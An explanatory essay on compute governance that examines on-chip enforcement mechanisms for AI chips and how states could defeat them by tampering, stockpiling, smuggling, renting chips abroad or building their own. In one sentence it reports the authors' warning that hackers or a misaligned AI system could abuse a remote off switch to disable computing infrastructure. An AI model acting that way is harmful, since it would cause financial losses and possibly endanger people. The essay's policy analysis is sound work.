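# Compute-governance scholars on the limits of hardware enforcement against states

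## What did these authors propose, and how sure were they?

Compute governance means steering artificial intelligence through the computing power, or "compute", it runs on. Developers train the most capable AI systems on thousands of specialized chips at once, so a government that can count those chips or decide who may buy them gains some influence over who builds such systems. Some governments already act on this by paying for chip production at home, and the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China through export controls, which limit what companies may sell to particular countries and buyers.

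A newer idea is to enforce rules through the chip itself. A hardware-enabled, or on-chip, mechanism is a security feature in an AI chip or its attached hardware that reports on or limits what the chip does. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) examines several such mechanisms as part of a long survey of compute policy. It mostly concerns regulators and companies. States are harder to constrain because they have their own laboratories for taking chips apart, and they can also stockpile chips, smuggle them or try to make their own.

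### Why chips are easier to control than code

Sastry and colleagues use "AI chips" to mean high-end data-center chips for AI work, which excludes consumer hardware and most of the electronics in weapons. Lennart Heim, the second author, said in the interview *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* that the chips in tanks and rockets are closer to the one in a washing machine.

An AI system has three technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can easily copy a published dataset or algorithm, and taking down the original does not remove the copies. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is different because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because very few firms can produce it.

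Large-scale training is detectable because it takes thousands of chips in buildings that draw a lot of power. The authors cite an estimate that only about 140 data centers above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. They add that an owner could hide a data center underground or inside another industrial site, and that finding the building does not reveal which models run in it.

A good is excludable if its holder can keep others from using it. Whoever has an AI chip can do this simply by unplugging it, and computing power that one user is consuming is unavailable to others. But excludability benefits whoever holds the chips, so it helps a government that has bought or seized them as much as it helps a regulator who has withheld them.

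Quantifiability is the simplest of the properties. Inspectors can count chips, and each chip has measurable specifications, such as operations per second, memory and the speed of its links to other chips.

When the authors wrote, the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It depended on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns and which only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for designing data-center graphics processors, the chips that do most AI training. Sastry and colleagues warn that this market concentration could change.

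They argue that these properties of compute can give a government three capacities. Visibility is knowing who is developing and using AI, for instance through mandatory reports from cloud providers or an international registry of chips. Allocation is changing who gets compute, through subsidies, export controls or, most ambitiously, a public reserve that buys up new chips and releases them at a chosen pace. Enforcement is preventing violations of a rule or responding to them.

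The authors consider allocation alone a blunt tool because the government must know in advance which buyers will do harm, and the same buyer may run harmless and harmful jobs on the same machines. Determined buyers also often find a way around limits on access. Governments usually then punish violators with fines, prosecution or a cutoff of further chips. Fines and prosecution, at least, have little effect on a foreign government, which makes a rule that enforces itself appealing.

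### Four ways to make a rule enforce itself

Sastry and colleagues describe four schemes for what they call technically enabled enforcement. Where there is a choice, they prefer hardware to software, because a malicious user can easily modify software, while a feature built into the chip moves with it and keeps working under any owner. Their stated aim is to remove the ability to run a forbidden job, whereas ordinary law only makes the job less attractive. In a footnote, they more modestly hope that altering the hardware will prove difficult and expensive. The difference matters a great deal for a state with money and engineers to put into altering the chips.

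The bluntest scheme limits networking between chips. Training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) takes thousands of chips, which each do a share of the work and constantly exchange results over very fast links. Under the proposal, a chip could exchange data at full speed with a set number of pre-authorized chips, but only very slowly with anything outside that group. A buyer might then be unable to combine ten thousand chips to train a very large model, while jobs that fit inside a group would run as before. The manufacturer builds the limit in, so nobody has to hold a key from day to day, but someone must decide how large a group may be and how slow the outside links must be. The authors leave the right bandwidth limit to further research and do not say who would authorize the groups.

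Capping chips' networking would let a country keep selling them to a rival for ordinary purposes while withholding only the means of building a supercomputer. The US government had already invited public comment on technical solutions of this sort when it revised its chip controls. But in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the longer work, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues state that such chips "do not exist today", though engineers could potentially develop them. The scheme also assumes that training requires a lot of communication between chips. Sastry and colleagues point out elsewhere that progress in training with less communication could let a developer split one run across several data centers, and the same progress would presumably make a networking cap less effective.

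Remote enforcement goes further, since it keeps a regulator in contact with the chip after the sale. It builds on remote attestation, a cryptographic report by which a device proves to a distant party what state it is in. The steps are roughly these:

1. A small co-processor on the chip holds a digital certificate, which carries a cryptographic signature and serves as the chip's license.
2. The regulator periodically renews the authorization, and the chip's producer administers the system.
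3. If the policy on permitted uses changes, the new policy reaches the chip as a firmware update (firmware being the low-level software that runs the device).
4. If the license expires or turns out to be illegitimate, the chip stops working or slows down.

Such a license could stop a use that the regulator forbids, or any further use by an owner who has broken the rules, wherever the chip is. Sastry and colleagues present this as a way to "digitize" export controls, which now have to target whole countries and organizations because governments cannot reliably see what anyone does with an exported chip. The regulator and, in practice, the manufacturer would hold the keys. A government that bought such chips for its own data centers would therefore need a foreign regulator's continuing consent to use them, which is a strong reason to avoid them if it has any alternative.

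The authors warn that hostile hackers, or even a misaligned AI system, could use an off switch to disable computing infrastructure, causing large financial losses and possibly endangering people. If anyone adopts the mechanism at all, the authors would limit it to a narrow set of cases in which fast enforcement is especially valuable.

A related proposal divides control over large training runs among several parties. The chips would begin processing only once every party had cryptographically signed the job, giving each one a veto. The signatories might be government regulators and independent auditors, or an international body. This would stop a single developer from starting a dangerous run on its own judgment. To decide sensibly, the signatories would need information about the run, including details the developer may want to keep secret. The authors suggest research into zero-knowledge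 proofs, which use cryptography to show that a claim is true without disclosing the information behind it. They also concede that a scheme meant to spread power could concentrate a great deal of it in the veto holders.

Their precedent is the permissive action link, a lock on nuclear weapons that opens only when more than one authorized person takes part. It shows that governments will accept shared control over a very dangerous technology. It is weaker evidence about rivals, because it protects a government's own weapons from error or malice by the people who handle them, while a lock on exported chips might have to hold against the government that owns the chips.

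The last scheme, which Sastry and colleagues call digital norm enforcement, needs no new hardware. Many developers rent their compute from cloud providers, who can cap how much a customer uses or attach conditions to it. A developer planning a large deployment might first have to submit audit results for its model, an idea Heim and Janet Egan proposed in 2023. If the developer breaks the rules, the provider cuts off access. The authors want government to write the rules, because a company that earns money from each customer has a motive to grant too much access. This is the most practical of the four schemes, but it has the least to offer against a state that runs its own data centers, because no outside provider can cut off its access.

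### How sure were they?

Sastry and colleagues were not very sure of their proposals. They call technically enabled enforcement "highly speculative", with feasibility and robustness unproven, and offer their examples as "directions for investigation rather than shovel-ready interventions". They also say that they leave out many of the security and engineering details needed for the mechanisms to withstand attack. That is a large omission for enforcement against states, which depends mostly on resistance to attack. More than a year later, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) still listed protection against well-resourced attackers, potentially including states, among the problems needing further work.

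They also don't think the mechanisms can work in isolation. Regulators would still need traditional enforcement, as well as ways to check that the mechanisms are intact. A government can send inspectors within its own country, but inspection abroad depends on the other government's consent, so mechanisms meant to reduce policing would still require some where it is hardest to do. If the engineering works, they expect automation to make penalties much more likely to follow violations and to reduce the need for costly physical enforcement.

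Other caveats apply to compute governance as a whole. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability, and better chips lower the price of that compute, so each year somewhat more actors can reach that level with hardware that is harder to spot. Sastry and colleagues think controls can still affect the most advanced models, as long as larger training runs keep producing better models and only a few actors can afford them. Some dangerous systems may never need much compute. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins at a superhuman level and took about a hundredth of the compute of models like GPT-4. The longer work also lists evasion and decoupling as limits on controls. Decoupling is the growth of a separate chip supply chain outside the reach of the United States and its allies.

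The paper's nineteen authors "vary significantly" in their views on which mechanisms, if any, would be desirable. Eight are listed as primary authors, led by Girish Sastry of OpenAI, Heim, and Haydn Belfield of Cambridge. According to a note under the abstract, each author contributed ideas or writing, but authorship does not imply agreement with every claim or endorsement by anyone's employer. Five authors gave OpenAI as an affiliation, and in their summary Heim, Anderljung and colleagues call the suspicion of bias toward AI developers healthy. They add that many of the mechanisms had received only "cursory investigation".

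Heim has also written on compute alone and with smaller groups. The February 2024 paper gives his affiliation as the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, and he wrote the summary for its blog with three of his coauthors. On March 28, 2024, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) argued in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that compute governance matters because it is feasible. The article appeared in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, whose *Lennart Heim* page described him as the leader of GovAI's compute governance work. By then he was also working at RAND, an American policy research organization, where he was employed from January 2024 to December 2025, according to RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro*. He led RAND's compute team until he left, and is now an independent researcher in Washington. GovAI's *Lennart Heim* page lists him as an adjunct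 fellow. He wrote his work from the RAND years alone or with colleagues there, and it does not represent the views of his eighteen coauthors on the 2024 paper.

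## Can a state that holds the chips defeat the mechanism?

A government that obtains AI chips can study them in its own laboratories for years and sacrifice some in the process. Sastry and colleagues hope that tampering will still be difficult and expensive, because many of the features that make compute hard to manufacture also make it hard to modify.

The hope is that defeating the mechanism would cost too much, but the footnote that expresses it gives no figure and does not distinguish companies from states. A sum that would deter a company might be a minor item in a state's chip budget.

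The argument from manufacturing is also only partly convincing, because a country that cannot make advanced chips may still be quite good at taking them apart. Newer chips have smaller features and more layers of wiring, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* supports the view that this makes a particular security circuit harder to find and attack. But altering a chip is a much smaller job than making one, since an attacker only has to change the few transistors that matter rather than get billions right. The instruments chip makers need to learn why some finished chips fail also work for attackers, and some of this equipment is getting cheaper.

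In a blog post he wrote alone, *Considerations and Limitations for AI Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms*, Heim says that enthusiasm for these mechanisms should be tempered and that tamper resistance depends on correct implementation. A mechanism with a sound design can still fail because of one programming error. Designers might build such a mechanism on trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor. Rohlf (2024), a security practitioner who reviewed two early proposals, points out that these environments often have the same kinds of software flaws as ordinary programs.

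*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* defines hardware as tamper-proof if no relevant attacker has the means to tamper with it, and as tamper-resistant if some but not all of those attackers cannot afford to. A chip that only states can open could therefore count as tamper-resistant.

A state's ability to defeat the mechanism also depends on whether it minds being caught. A state that has signed an agreement on AI may want to cheat secretly, which limits the methods it can use and the number of chips it can tamper with. If a state instead obtained its chips against the seller's wishes, it has little reason to hide what it does to them.

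### What RAND examined

Gabriel Kulp, Daniel Gonzales, Heim and four other colleagues at RAND had already addressed these questions in the working paper *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, published on January 18, 2024, about a month before the joint paper. Its subtitle refers to technical solutions that would exempt chips from two categories of US export control. A company might then be able to sell a chip to an otherwise restricted buyer if the chip limited its own use. That makes the buyer, and presumably the buyer's government, an obvious potential attacker. According to the abstract, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, the paper analyzes threats to such mechanisms, possible attack routes and protections that could counter them.

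One of the two mechanisms they discuss is the "fixed set", a version of the networking cap. The cap would hold against the owner only if the chips detected altered firmware or an added chip and then stopped working.

The other mechanism, offline licensing, resembles the remote enforcement in the joint paper, but each license covers a set amount of computing. A meter on the chip measures this, for instance by counting clock cycles or the data moved to memory. Intel already sells some processors with functions that customers unlock by buying a license.

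Cryptography can prevent the simplest frauds. A signature stops the owner from forging licenses, a serial number stops the reuse of an old license, and a device number stops one license from serving many chips. But the chip has to perform these checks. It must store the device number and the issuer's public key in memory that the owner cannot alter, and both the meter and the circuit that slows the chip down must keep working. An owner who can physically change the right part can therefore evade the license without breaking the cryptography.

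RAND also held a workshop in April 2024, at which 13 experts considered four mechanisms and gave their views on simple and broad designs, and published the results in June 2025. A general-purpose device can enforce rules written after it is built, but a device with one narrow task has fewer parts to attack, and engineers can test it more thoroughly.

### One break for all the chips, or one for each

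Rohlf points out that an attacker who finds a software flaw shared by every chip can cheaply defeat them all. The cost could be far higher if each chip holds its own secret key and the attacker needs custom hardware to extract every one. Rohlf argues that a mechanism has to be extremely costly to defeat, and that the attacker's costs should grow at least in proportion to the number of chips.

Suppose, for illustration, that a state wants 100,000 working chips at $30,000 each, or $3 billion in all. If its engineers spend $100 million on a single break that works on every chip, the total rises to $3.1 billion, about 3 percent more.

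Now suppose that the state must attack each chip separately, that each attack costs $5,000, and that one attack in five ruins the chip. To end up with 100,000 working chips, the state must buy 125,000. The attacks cost $625 million and the 25,000 ruined chips cost $750 million, so the state spends about 46 percent more than the price of 100,000 chips.

In general, let F be the one-off cost of finding a break, p the price of a chip, a the cost of attacking one chip, and r the fraction of chips that the attacks ruin. Then N working chips cost

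F + N × (p + a) / (1 − r).

The one-off cost matters less and less as the order grows, while the cost per chip stays the same. With the same invented prices, the added cost is as follows:

| Working chips wanted | One $100 million break | $5,000 attacks that ruin one chip in five |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 333% | 46% |
| 100,000 | 3% | 46% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3% | 46% |

Breaking the mechanism once would be extremely expensive for a criminal group that wanted a thousand chips, but would cost a large state almost nothing relative to its budget. A mechanism can therefore raise the cost of breaking a rule, yet the increase may matter very little to a government.

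A 46 percent surcharge is more serious, though a state that sees AI as a matter of national security might well pay it. Losing chips could hurt the state more than the extra expense, since a state that has 100,000 chips and cannot get any more would be left with 80,000. The ruin rate also has more potential to raise the price. If the attacks destroyed nine chips in ten, each working chip would cost $350,000.

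Designers can make a shared flaw less useful. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests varying the design between chips, so that one break opens only a fraction of them. If the 100,000 chips in the example came in four designs, and each needed its own $100 million break, the added cost would be 13 percent. Attackers would also have to start again with each new generation of chips, about every two years, if the manufacturer had fixed the old flaws.

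The fixed set is weaker than licensing in one respect, because an attacker may not need to break every chip. A small number of compromised devices could connect groups that are supposed to be separate and let them train one model together. If 1,000 of the 100,000 chips were enough, even the chip-by-chip attack would cost less than $14 million, or about half a percent of the purchase price of all 100,000. Under licensing, each unlicensed chip stays locked until someone breaks it.

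A state can also look for a single easy break outside the chip. Rohlf expects governments to target the source code and the devices of the engineers who write it. He thinks physical attacks are usually within a state's abilities if it can get enough chips to practice on. The iPhone's Secure Enclave, a protected processor that has largely withstood attacks in recent years, is one encouraging precedent. But Rohlf expects an adversary to invest far more in getting around export controls than anyone has invested in breaking into a phone.

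### Designs meant to withstand a state

Some engineers think much stronger protection is possible. The best-known proposal is flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a version in which a sealed enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and a second processor, called the "guarantee processor". This processor sits between the chip and the outside world and has access to all the data and instructions that pass. It can report on the chip's work without revealing the owner's secrets, and it can also enforce rules if the parties want it to.

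Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe what the enclosure would have to do in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. If the device only reports on past use, the enclosure only has to show traces of tampering. A promise about future use is harder to secure, because an owner who no longer cares about discovery could open the box. The enclosure would then have to destroy the chip before the attacker got control of it. Sensors might monitor a fine conductive mesh in the enclosure's walls, with a battery to keep them running when the power is off. A break in the mesh would set off a surge of voltage, or perhaps a small heat-producing charge on the chip's surface. In the cost example, this is an attempt to raise the ruin rate, since the attacker would lose the whole chip if the attack failed.

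AI chips are hard to seal in an enclosure. One of Nvidia's recent models gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so the enclosure must let air or liquid carry the heat away without giving an attacker a way in. Chips also fail, and sealing them makes repairs harder. A larger enclosure around many chips would be quicker to design and deploy, but an attacker who defeated it would reach every chip inside. If the enclosure held eight chips, a $5,000 attack would cost $625 per chip.

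Secure enclosures exist for smaller devices. Petrie and Aarne count four products, from IBM and a company called Private Machines, that have the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government standard for cryptographic hardware. Researchers have broken an older IBM device, but nobody has publicly broken these four. That is weak evidence that states cannot break them, because a state has no reason to announce its success. Petrie and Aarne conclude that "nation-state attackers can likely compromise the best current secure enclosures", though they add that the cost per device is difficult to estimate.

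That unknown cost matters most in the example. FlexHEG would be a serious obstacle even to a state if the cost were $50,000 a chip, but not if it were $500. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a separate project take on enclosures that could withstand an open attack by a state. They note that governments with classified knowledge of hardware security might be better placed to judge whether such enclosures are feasible.

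flexHEG is still an early prototype, which its developers demonstrated in November 2024. According to the LessWrong post *can hardware save us from software*, two funders gave flexHEG projects about $4 million that month, but the system was not ready for deployment and no flexHEG projects were active when the post appeared. Petrie and Aarne think deployment could take two to four years if the parts are easy to fit to existing hardware, but would otherwise have to wait until chip designers built them in.

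A later design puts the defense inside the chip's own circuits. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes scattering thousands of small "security blocks" across each AI chip. Every block controls some simple but necessary operation, such as adding numbers or routing data, and works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random number and sends it out to whoever authorizes use of the chip.
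3. The authorizer signs a license that is valid only for that number and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance, which then falls with every operation.
5. At zero, the block stops doing its job, and the chip's calculations go wrong.

The chip turns itself off unless it keeps receiving permission, because an owner could block an "off" signal by disconnecting the chip from the internet and shielding it. Each signature-checking block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use only around 0.5 percent of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100. In the main design, the blocks contain no secret keys for an attacker to extract, since checking a signature requires only the public key.

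Defending a computer system is usually hard because an attacker has to succeed only once. Petrie argues that his design reverses this, because the attacker must get past every block without damaging the chip. Suppose that an attacker can safely disable any one block 99.9 percent of the time, and that the attempts are independent. With 1,000 blocks, about 37 percent of chips would survive. With 10,000 blocks, fewer than one in 20,000 would. At the prices in the invented example, the first survival rate would raise the cost of a working chip to about $95,000, and the second would make the attack pointless.

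The weak point is the assumption that the blocks fail independently. A stolen signing key would let the attacker issue valid licenses to any number of chips, and a flaw in the signature algorithm could have the same effect. Either would let the attacker defeat the blocks all at once, without the expense of breaking each one. Petrie proposes splitting the signing power among several parties, using different keys for different batches of chips, and mixing several kinds of block, including some that use no cryptography. These measures would limit the damage from any one failure, but they add to what the manufacturer has to design and check.

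The main attacker Petrie has in mind is a secret, non-state project with a budget of about $1 billion. He calls a state that openly tries to unlock its chips the "ambitious" case, and warns that such a state might know of secret weaknesses in the cryptography or take part in designing and making the chips. The proposal is still only a design, and building it would take years and require the help of leading chip designers. A fault in the blocks could also stop legitimate owners from using their chips.

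Tests on real AI hardware would help settle how much a state would have to spend to defeat these protections. Most research on tampering concerns smart cards and other low-power devices, and according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, nobody has extensively tested the usual protections on high-performance AI chips. Petrie and Aarne want outside teams to attack complete flexHEG systems, and those attacks could at least produce a first estimate of the cost per chip.

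## What about the chips that the mechanism never reaches?

Even an unbreakable mechanism would govern only the chips that contain it. A state can go on using older chips, smuggle in new ones that lack the mechanism, rent computing power abroad or build its own hardware. Here, a controlled chip means one with a working hardware-enabled mechanism and an uncontrolled chip means one without, regardless of their status under export rules.

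Sastry and colleagues discuss evasion as a problem for compute governance as a whole, with US export controls on China as their main example. In the short term, they point to smuggling, chips that the export rules do not cover, and access through cloud providers. Later, a buyer who cannot get the best chips has reason to combine larger numbers of weaker ones. They also consider gaming processors, which a developer could in principle link in large numbers to train a model, and warn that the loss of performance might not deter a motivated actor.

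They also expect restrictions to strengthen China's economic incentive to build a supply chain free of US involvement. Doing so would be "incredibly challenging", but it could eventually make AI harder to govern through compute in general. They do not mention stockpiles here, although buying chips early is probably the easiest way around a mechanism that takes years to develop.

### What Heim says about stockpiles

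Heim discussed stockpiles in 2025, in commentaries about export controls rather than on-chip mechanisms. In one of them, RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson*, he and Ashley Lin argue that slow changes to the US rules gave Chinese companies time to stock up. The Chinese developer DeepSeek acquired a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the restrictions began. It later trained its V3 model on the H800, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with the October 2022 controls. Lin and Heim say the Commerce Department realized its mistake within about a month, but it did not ban the chip until October 2023.

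Chinese firms also stockpiled high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged into AI chips, before a US ban. News of the planned ban came out in July 2024, and the ban followed in December. By then, according to Heim's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (RAND, 2025), the firms had bought enough for the next few years. An on-chip mechanism would probably give buyers much more than five months' notice.

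In *The Rise of DeepSeek*, Heim (2025) describes a stockpile as creating a time lag before restrictions take effect. China was still running data centers that it had filled with tens of thousands of chips before the restrictions, and he expected the real test to come when their owners needed to upgrade or expand.

In the largest failure Heim identifies, TSMC made about 3 million chip dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, for the Chinese company Huawei, which had ordered them through a proxy. Heim estimates that together they have about as much computing power as 1 million Nvidia H100s. This case involved neither old stock nor smuggling. Huawei designed the chips itself, so a mechanism that Nvidia built into its own products would not have been in any of them.

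In the same RAND commentary, Heim says that export controls "do not create absolute barriers" but impose costs that have substantially slowed China. This is very close to the view that hardware mechanisms raise the cost of breaking a rule without guaranteeing that anyone keeps it, though Heim is judging controls on sales. He also explains why higher costs may fail to stop a particular project. A manufacturer with few production lines can still make one flagship product, and a country with much less compute than its rival can still train a competitive model if it prioritizes that model. A mechanism that reaches only some chips may therefore be quite useful for slowing a rival's whole AI industry but nearly useless for preventing one dangerous training run.

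### How much of the stock a mechanism could cover

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state holds 1,000,000 uncontrolled chips when the mechanism is introduced. Each year it obtains another 300,000 uncontrolled chips and buys 500,000 controlled ones. After two years, 38 percent of its chips are controlled. If a foreign regulator then switched off every controlled chip, the state would still have 1.6 million working chips, more than it started with.

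In general, let U be the initial uncontrolled stock, u the uncontrolled chips the state adds each year, and c the controlled chips it adds each year. After t years, the controlled share is

c × t / (U + u × t + c × t).

| Years since the mechanism arrived | Uncontrolled chips | Controlled chips | Controlled share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 million | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 1.3 million | 0.5 million | 28% |
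| 2 | 1.6 million | 1.0 million | 38% |
| 5 | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 50% |
| 10 | 4.0 million | 5.0 million | 56% |

The share can never exceed 62.5 percent, because only 500,000 of the 800,000 chips that arrive each year are controlled.

The table assumes that chips last forever. If the state retires every chip after five years, the original million will be gone by the fifth year, but the state will still have the 1.5 million uncontrolled chips it has obtained since. So the initial stockpile lasts a few years, but the state will have uncontrolled chips for as long as smuggling or domestic production continues.

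Counting chips also understates how much newer ones matter. Heim estimates that China might need 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s. If each controlled chip in the example were as powerful as three uncontrolled ones, the mechanism would cover 65 percent of the state's computing power after two years. A shutdown would then do much more damage, but the 1.6 million uncontrolled chips would keep working.

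Whether those chips are enough depends on what the state wants to train. Suppose a frontier model takes 100,000 uncontrolled chips when the mechanism arrives, and the number triples each year. After two years it would take 900,000, which the state could supply. After three years it would take 2.7 million, and the state would have only 1.9 million. From then on, the state would need controlled chips to keep up with the frontier.

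But the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. It halved roughly every eight months over the 12 years to 2025, according to Lin and Heim's RAND commentary. At that rate, a dangerous model that takes 800,000 uncontrolled chips today would take 100,000 in two years. A mechanism could therefore become less able to keep a state from gaining a particular ability, even as it keeps that state further from the frontier.

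### How many uncontrolled chips China has

As far as is publicly known, chips with the kinds of mechanism that Sastry and colleagues describe are not yet on general sale, so practically all the chips now in China lack them. Analysts usually measure this stock in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two estimates of China's total compute. One analyst counted chip shipments, reported smuggling, domestic production and cloud access, and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A colleague estimated demand from the work Chinese AI companies do and got 2.8 million. The colleague admits to a good deal of "vibes-based guessing", so the agreement between the two figures is less reassuring than it looks.

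Jeong (2026), in *46% of China's AI computing power depends on Nvidia chips*, reports a higher forecast from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. It expects China to have 4.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and, if earlier trends continue, 8.8 million a year later. Even if every chip in that increase carried a working mechanism, a little over half of China's computing power would remain uncontrolled at the end of 2027.

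Much of the present stock seems to have arrived illegally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total compute. Indictments and investigative reports alone point to nearly 300,000, so the low end has fairly direct evidence behind it, while the higher figures depend on assumptions about how much smuggling goes undetected. When Heim compared the TSMC dies with smuggled chips in spring 2025, he put even the highest smuggling estimates in the tens of thousands. Smuggling now looks about as important a source of chips as the TSMC failure.

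Trade records also suggest smuggling on a large scale. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The same month, C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced restricted Nvidia chips to China through university purchases and transshipment in Southeast Asia. A location-reporting mechanism might expose some future shipments of this kind, but it could do nothing about chips that entered China without one.

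Governments can also add to the uncontrolled stock by choice. The United States has relaxed its restrictions on Nvidia's H200. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the research institute IAPS, calculates that selling China 890,000 of them, the most it considers, would raise the country's processing power by over 250 percent relative to its projected 2026 baseline. That baseline must be far smaller than ChinaTalk's total of 2.7 million, because an H200 calculates about as fast as an H100 and 890,000 more would add only about a third to that total. Any H200s that Nvidia sold without a mechanism would remain uncontrolled for as long as they lasted.

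### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies increasingly train models on rented chips abroad and run the finished models at home, a compromise described in Wallstreetcn's *The risks of Chinese companies using Southeast Asian compute are rising*. This was mostly legal when the article appeared in August 2026, because US rules applied to the movement of goods. A data center in Malaysia could buy its chips lawfully while a Chinese customer sent it jobs over the internet. A location check would not detect this arrangement, since every chip would be where it was supposed to be.

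Estimates of this rented compute vary even more than those of smuggling. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents, with the low end more likely. The Institute for Progress estimates about 1 million in 2026, or 24 percent of China's AI compute. Its projection of 2.8 million by the end of 2027 was made before the latest US rule.

That rule took effect on November 19, 2026. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued it to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) explains that a supplier now needs a license to provide advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data center serving Chinese companies above a set level. The rule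 treats a company as Chinese if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, and it also covers Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo.

The licensing threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which Jeong's article equates to about 750 H100s. A frontier training cluster is far larger. Operators cannot easily avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work among several buildings, because linked data centers count together. Operators already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a license.

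The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is a US-headquartered company. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) notes an exemption for the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. Someone will presumably have to check that customers who claim this exemption are not training other kinds of systems.

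Enforcement depends on what suppliers know about their customers, and a Chinese company could hide behind a foreign shell company. Enforcement also depends on staff. According to Jeong, the United States had eight export control officers abroad in 2025 and plans to have 20 by the end of 2026. It wants to have 65 by the end of 2027 if Congress approves the money.

Early signs suggest that the rule will hurt. Jeong reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all foreign compute. Damac, an Emirati company that has supplied Nvidia computing to China's Alibaba, canceled a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia the day after the rule took effect. Still, the rule is only weeks old, and Washington could change course. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, treats a more transactional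 approach to China as one possible future for US technology controls.

Rented chips are the easiest uncontrolled chips for the United States to take away from China. Their owners are outside China, want to keep buying American hardware and can stop serving a customer without any special circuit. But if the rule had ended all foreign rentals by the end of 2026, China would still have had about 3.5 million of the 4.6 million H100-equivalents that the Institute for Progress expected it to have.

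### Can China make enough of its own?

Analysts disagree sharply about China's own chip production. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, thinks Huawei could obtain millions of Ascend dies from SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. It estimates that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month with its advanced technology at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If all that capacity went to Ascend, SMIC could make tens of millions of dies a year.

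The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) expects Huawei to fall further behind Nvidia. It makes what it considers a very aggressive assumption, that Huawei will produce 800,000 AI chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Even then, the total computing power of Huawei's chips would fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's to 4 percent and then to 2 percent, because Nvidia's output would grow faster. In congressional testimony from June 2026, the Hudson Institute cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of only 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States.

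These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because SemiAnalysis counts the dies SMIC could make, while the others compare finished computing power. A die is not much use for AI until it is packaged with high-bandwidth memory, and China may run short of that memory well before it runs short of dies. Heim and Lin also considered Huawei uncompetitive in early 2025. Its 2022 chip was only 1.2 times as fast as the previous generation, while industry leaders were tripling performance between generations. Blablová and Rahman, writing for Epoch AI, agree that Chinese hardware has been closing the gap on several measures, but say China's top developers still rely mainly on Nvidia.

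For enforcement, Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's matters less than whether China could supply a large training run by itself. A cluster of 100,000 B200s is a reasonable benchmark. A year's entire output would fall short of one such cluster under the lower Institute for Progress estimate and exceed one under the higher estimate. Under CFR's aggressive assumption of 2 million chips, and at Heim's ratio of three Huawei chips to one B200, China could build six such clusters. Domestic production alone therefore might or might not support a frontier project in 2026, but China could also use chips from other sources.

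### Would the mechanisms themselves drive buyers away?

Mechanisms could make this problem worse. A Chinese company that fears a foreign off switch has one more reason to buy from Huawei, and each purchase gives Huawei money and experience to improve its chips. If half the buyers of controlled chips in the coverage example switched to domestic ones, the state would add 550,000 uncontrolled chips and 250,000 controlled ones a year. After two years, the mechanism would cover 19 percent of the state's chips instead of 38 percent.

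Chinese distrust of American chips is already visible. In January 2026 Wei Shaojun, vice-president of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, urged Chinese companies to be cautious about ordering H200s, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). Some American politicians worry about losing Chinese customers. Rich McCormick, a Republican congressman, welcomed the relaxed rules because they would help American chips remain the standard.

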